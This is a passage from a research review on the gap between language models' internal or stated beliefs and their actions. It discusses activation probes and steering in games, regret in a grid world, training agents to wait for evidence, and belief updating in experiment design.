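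Steering had a modest effect in these games. In about 70% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance, it moved the model's choices closer to those it made when the opponent really had the strategy in question. In a simplified form of poker, steering gpt-oss towards believing that its opponent held a high card worked only about half the time.

When the researchers also wrote the probed belief into the prompt, the models' choices changed considerably, but their payoffs didn't consistently rise. So the models could respond to a belief they read without making the choices that would earn them the most.

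One reason the models did not always act on the probed beliefs was a bias towards the letter A. They often chose the best response to the probed belief with a probability above 0.9 when it was labelled A, but the probability was substantially lower and varied widely when it was labelled B. The bias towards A persisted even when A was not listed first. Stating the belief in the prompt reduced the bias but did not remove it. If one letter always stood for the selfish option in an experiment, researchers fitting a formula to the choices could easily mistake this bias for a preference about money.

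More capable models may have less trouble acting on their beliefs. In GPT-5.4 mini, the gap between beliefs and actions mostly disappeared in games with two actions but returned in games with three.

### Regret in a grid world

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied a simpler task with no opponent. An agent running on gpt-oss-20b had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal on a 9 × 9 grid drawn in text. At every step the prompt showed the whole grid, including the agent's position and whether it held the key. The researchers analysed 3,194 decisions from 200 attempts.

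They used probes to estimate the agent's credence in each possible state of the game, meaning its position, whether it held the key and whether the door was open. They did not assume that the agent valued reaching the goal. Instead, they inferred the value of each state from its choices, using a version of the logistic choice rule for four actions. The belief-action gap is then

gap = (expected value of the best action under the belief) − (expected value of the action taken)

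Suppose the probe gives a 60% chance that the agent is in cell 1 and a 40% chance that it is in cell 2. Moving left is worth 3 from cell 1 and 0 from cell 2, while moving up is worth 1 from cell 1 and 2 from cell 2. Under this belief, the expected value is 1.8 for moving left and 1.4 for moving up, so an agent that moves up has a gap of 0.4.

Some loss also comes from uncertainty. An agent that knew its cell could always choose the better move and would expect 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.6, which is 0.8 more than an agent that moves left without knowing its cell. The total expected regret is this 0.8 plus the gap of 0.4, or 1.2.

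Okcu and colleagues calculated these quantities when the agent had to act immediately and again after it had reasoned in text.

| Average over all decisions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of knowing the true state | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Uncertainty of the probed belief (entropy) | 1.494 | 2.085 |

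The gap shrank by more than 40%, even though the probed beliefs became less certain and less accurate. In states excluded from its training, the probe found the agent's exact position 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% afterwards. The researchers conclude that reasoning can make actions more consistent with beliefs without sharpening the beliefs.

However, the gap can shrink without any change in behaviour if the probe's estimate becomes less certain. In the example, moving up has a gap of 2 if the probe assigns cell 1 a probability of 100%. If it assigns each cell 50%, both moves have an expected value of 1.5, so the same move has a gap of zero. Total expected regret, which fell by only about 15%, may therefore be a better guide to how much reasoning helped.

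Before the agent reasoned, the inferred values predicted only 29.2% of its actions in new cases, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. After it reasoned, they predicted 45.2%. A gap calculated from values that barely predict the agent's choices is weak evidence that it acted against its preferences. The researchers also fitted the values separately before and after reasoning, so the two gaps may not be on the same scale.

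Their analysis of the reasoning itself doesn't depend on these values. They stopped the agent at many points and made it choose an action, which showed when its preferred action changed. They also asked it six questions about the current state of the grid. The preferred action changed 682 times, and in only 14 of those cases at least one of its six answers changed in accuracy. So the agent seldom changed its preferred action because it had corrected a mistake about where things were.

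Adding one sentence to the agent's reasoning, asserting that its second choice was correct, made the agent switch to that choice every time when its probability of taking its eventual action was below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time even when that probability was 0.95 or more. A neutral sentence changed the preferred action in only 9.6% of cases. This sensitivity to a single assertion is another reason to worry about the fairness labels in Lei and colleagues' prompts.

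Changing the activations had much less effect. Adding a pattern associated with a particular action produced that action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random pattern of the same size. Replacing all the activations for the last 12 pieces of reasoning text with activations from another decision worked in 20.8% of cases. These edits targeted the choice of action, not beliefs about the grid, but they show that researchers can read information from a place in the network without being able to control the decision from there.

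### Training agents to wait for evidence

Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, tested whether training could close the gap between belief and action in three models that process both images and text. Before each action, the agents wrote down which answers they still considered possible, so the beliefs in this study are written statements rather than the output of a probe.

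In one task, a red cylinder is under one of four cups. The agent has lifted cups 1 and 3 without finding it, so cups 2 and 4 are equally likely. It can now lift another cup or guess where the cylinder is. The untrained models often guessed too early. When the evidence was insufficient and their own statement still listed several possible answers, they gave a final answer on 3% to 68% of turns, depending on the model and the task.

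Rewarding correct answers doesn't reliably fix this, because a lucky guess gets the same reward as an answer based on evidence. Sin and colleagues instead used the simulator to calculate the exact probability of each answer given what the agent had seen. They scored each action by how readily a teacher who knew these probabilities would choose it. With two cups left, lifting one scores 0 and guessing scores −7.42, even if the guess is right.

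After the new training, average accuracy across three models and three sets of tasks rose from 25.6% to 42.7%, with gains in all nine combinations of model and task set. Two standard methods that rewarded only the final result lowered average accuracy by 1.0 and 5.1 percentage points. The agents given the new training answered on only 0.1% to 2.2% of the turns when the evidence was insufficient and their statement listed several possibilities.

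After the training, the agents did better because they gathered more evidence before answering. Their written beliefs didn't become consistently more accurate, and they answered no more accurately than before when they had the same amount of evidence. When one of the models was rewarded only for accurate statements, its accuracy on a set of simulated kitchen tasks was 19.7%, compared with 34.0% for the untrained model when it also wrote down its beliefs.

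The researchers' conclusion that the trained agents learned to act on what they believe is only partly right. In the training games, when one model's statement named a single answer, the model answered on 66% of turns if the evidence supported only one answer, but on 32% if the evidence still allowed several. An agent guided only by its written statement could not have told these situations apart. As with the stated probabilities that Yamin and colleagues tested, the choices must reflect something missing from the statement.

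An agent that had simply become reluctant to answer would also answer less often while several possibilities remained. One way to test whether the agent's statement affects its decision is to edit the statement from "cups 2, 4" to "cup 4" without changing what the agent has seen. If it does, the agent should become more likely to answer.

### When new results replace old beliefs

A person can act consistently on a belief and still revise it badly. In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how five leading models revised their beliefs while choosing experiments. The models searched for the best candidate in seven datasets on subjects such as proteins, chemical reactions and catalysts. In each round, they proposed a batch of candidates and saw how well these performed before choosing the next.

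The researchers varied how much the models could draw on what they already knew. One version of the prompt gave the real chemical names and properties, another replaced the names with generic labels, and a third removed all the chemistry. To measure beliefs, they had another language model read the models' reasoning and estimate how likely each component was to belong to the best candidate. They also inferred beliefs from the batches the models chose. The two measures agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.76.

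A rational agent can't predict which way its next result will move its belief, because if it could, it would already have changed that belief. Suppose a result justifies raising the credence that a certain ingredient is best from 30% to 50%, but a model raises it to 80%. Later results will tend to bring it back down, so the model's credences will tend to fall when they are high and rise when they are low. If the model instead raises its credence only to 35%, later results will tend to push it further up.

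Akke and colleagues found the pattern of over-reaction with all three kinds of prompt. Beliefs moved most after the first results, and later revisions were closer to what the evidence justified. Measurement error can create the same pattern, because an estimate that is too high by chance is usually followed by a lower one. The researchers corrected for this and still found over-reaction.

This finding counts against reading "beliefs dominate" to mean that models keep their prior beliefs regardless of the results they get. The aim in these experiments was to find the best-performing candidate, so the results were also the payoffs so far, and they displaced much of what the models had believed. The finding is still compatible with reading the phrase to mean that a model's current beliefs guide its choices. It does not bear directly on normative beliefs.

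The models also kept choosing candidates similar to those they had already tested. They mentioned exploration in 92% of their reasoning, but stating a stronger intention to explore did not lead them to choose more unusual candidates. Their choices became more exploratory when the researchers removed the record of earlier results from the prompt, which suggests that the record had led them to choose familiar options.

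The probes in the strategic games showed a different error. Llama updated its beliefs about its opponent's type by about the right amount in early rounds but by too little in later ones. The two findings don't contradict each other, because the tasks and the measures of belief both differ, but together they show that language models neither always over-react nor always under-react to evidence.

### What probes may miss or create

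A probe can appear to find a belief that the language model never formed. The prompt in the strategic games listed all of the opponent's moves, so the activations contained a record of them, and a probe could learn to count the moves itself. Sobotka and colleagues checked for this by training an equally simple formula on the move history alone. The formula estimated the opponent's strategy, the belief they used to calculate best responses, almost as accurately as the probe did. For that belief, the large loss in payoffs may show only that the models failed to use information in the prompt, whether or not they had formed a belief from it.

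In other cases, where the task was to identify the opponent's type or the game's equilibrium, the formula based on the history or payoffs did little better than chance, while the probe did clearly better. The activations must therefore have contained the results of some calculation by the model.

Probes can also miss beliefs. In the grid world, the agent's position was in the prompt at every step, so the model might look it up there when needed, without keeping a copy in the activations that the probe reads. This may be why the probe rarely finds the position after reasoning. In a word game that Sobotka and colleagues tested, asking the models for the secret word worked better than trying to read it from their activations.

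These errors make failed interventions hard to interpret. If steering doesn't change a choice, the model may be ignoring its belief, or the researcher may have altered something other than the belief the model uses. Sobotka and colleagues reply that the model has failed to use accurate information in either case. This reply is reasonable if "belief" means any accurate estimate that a probe can extract. But in the ordinary sense of the word, someone who merely overlooks an available fact isn't acting against their beliefs.

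Even a successful intervention might push the model towards an action without changing its belief. Varying the payoffs would help to distinguish such a push from a change in belief. In the game with Top and Bottom, raising the model's credence in Left from 40% to 60% should switch the best choice from Bottom to Top. If Bottom earned 10 points against Right instead of 6, Bottom should remain the best choice after the same change in credence. If the model switched to Top in both games, the intervention probably just pushed it towards Top. If it switched only in the first, it would be combining the altered belief with the payoffs.
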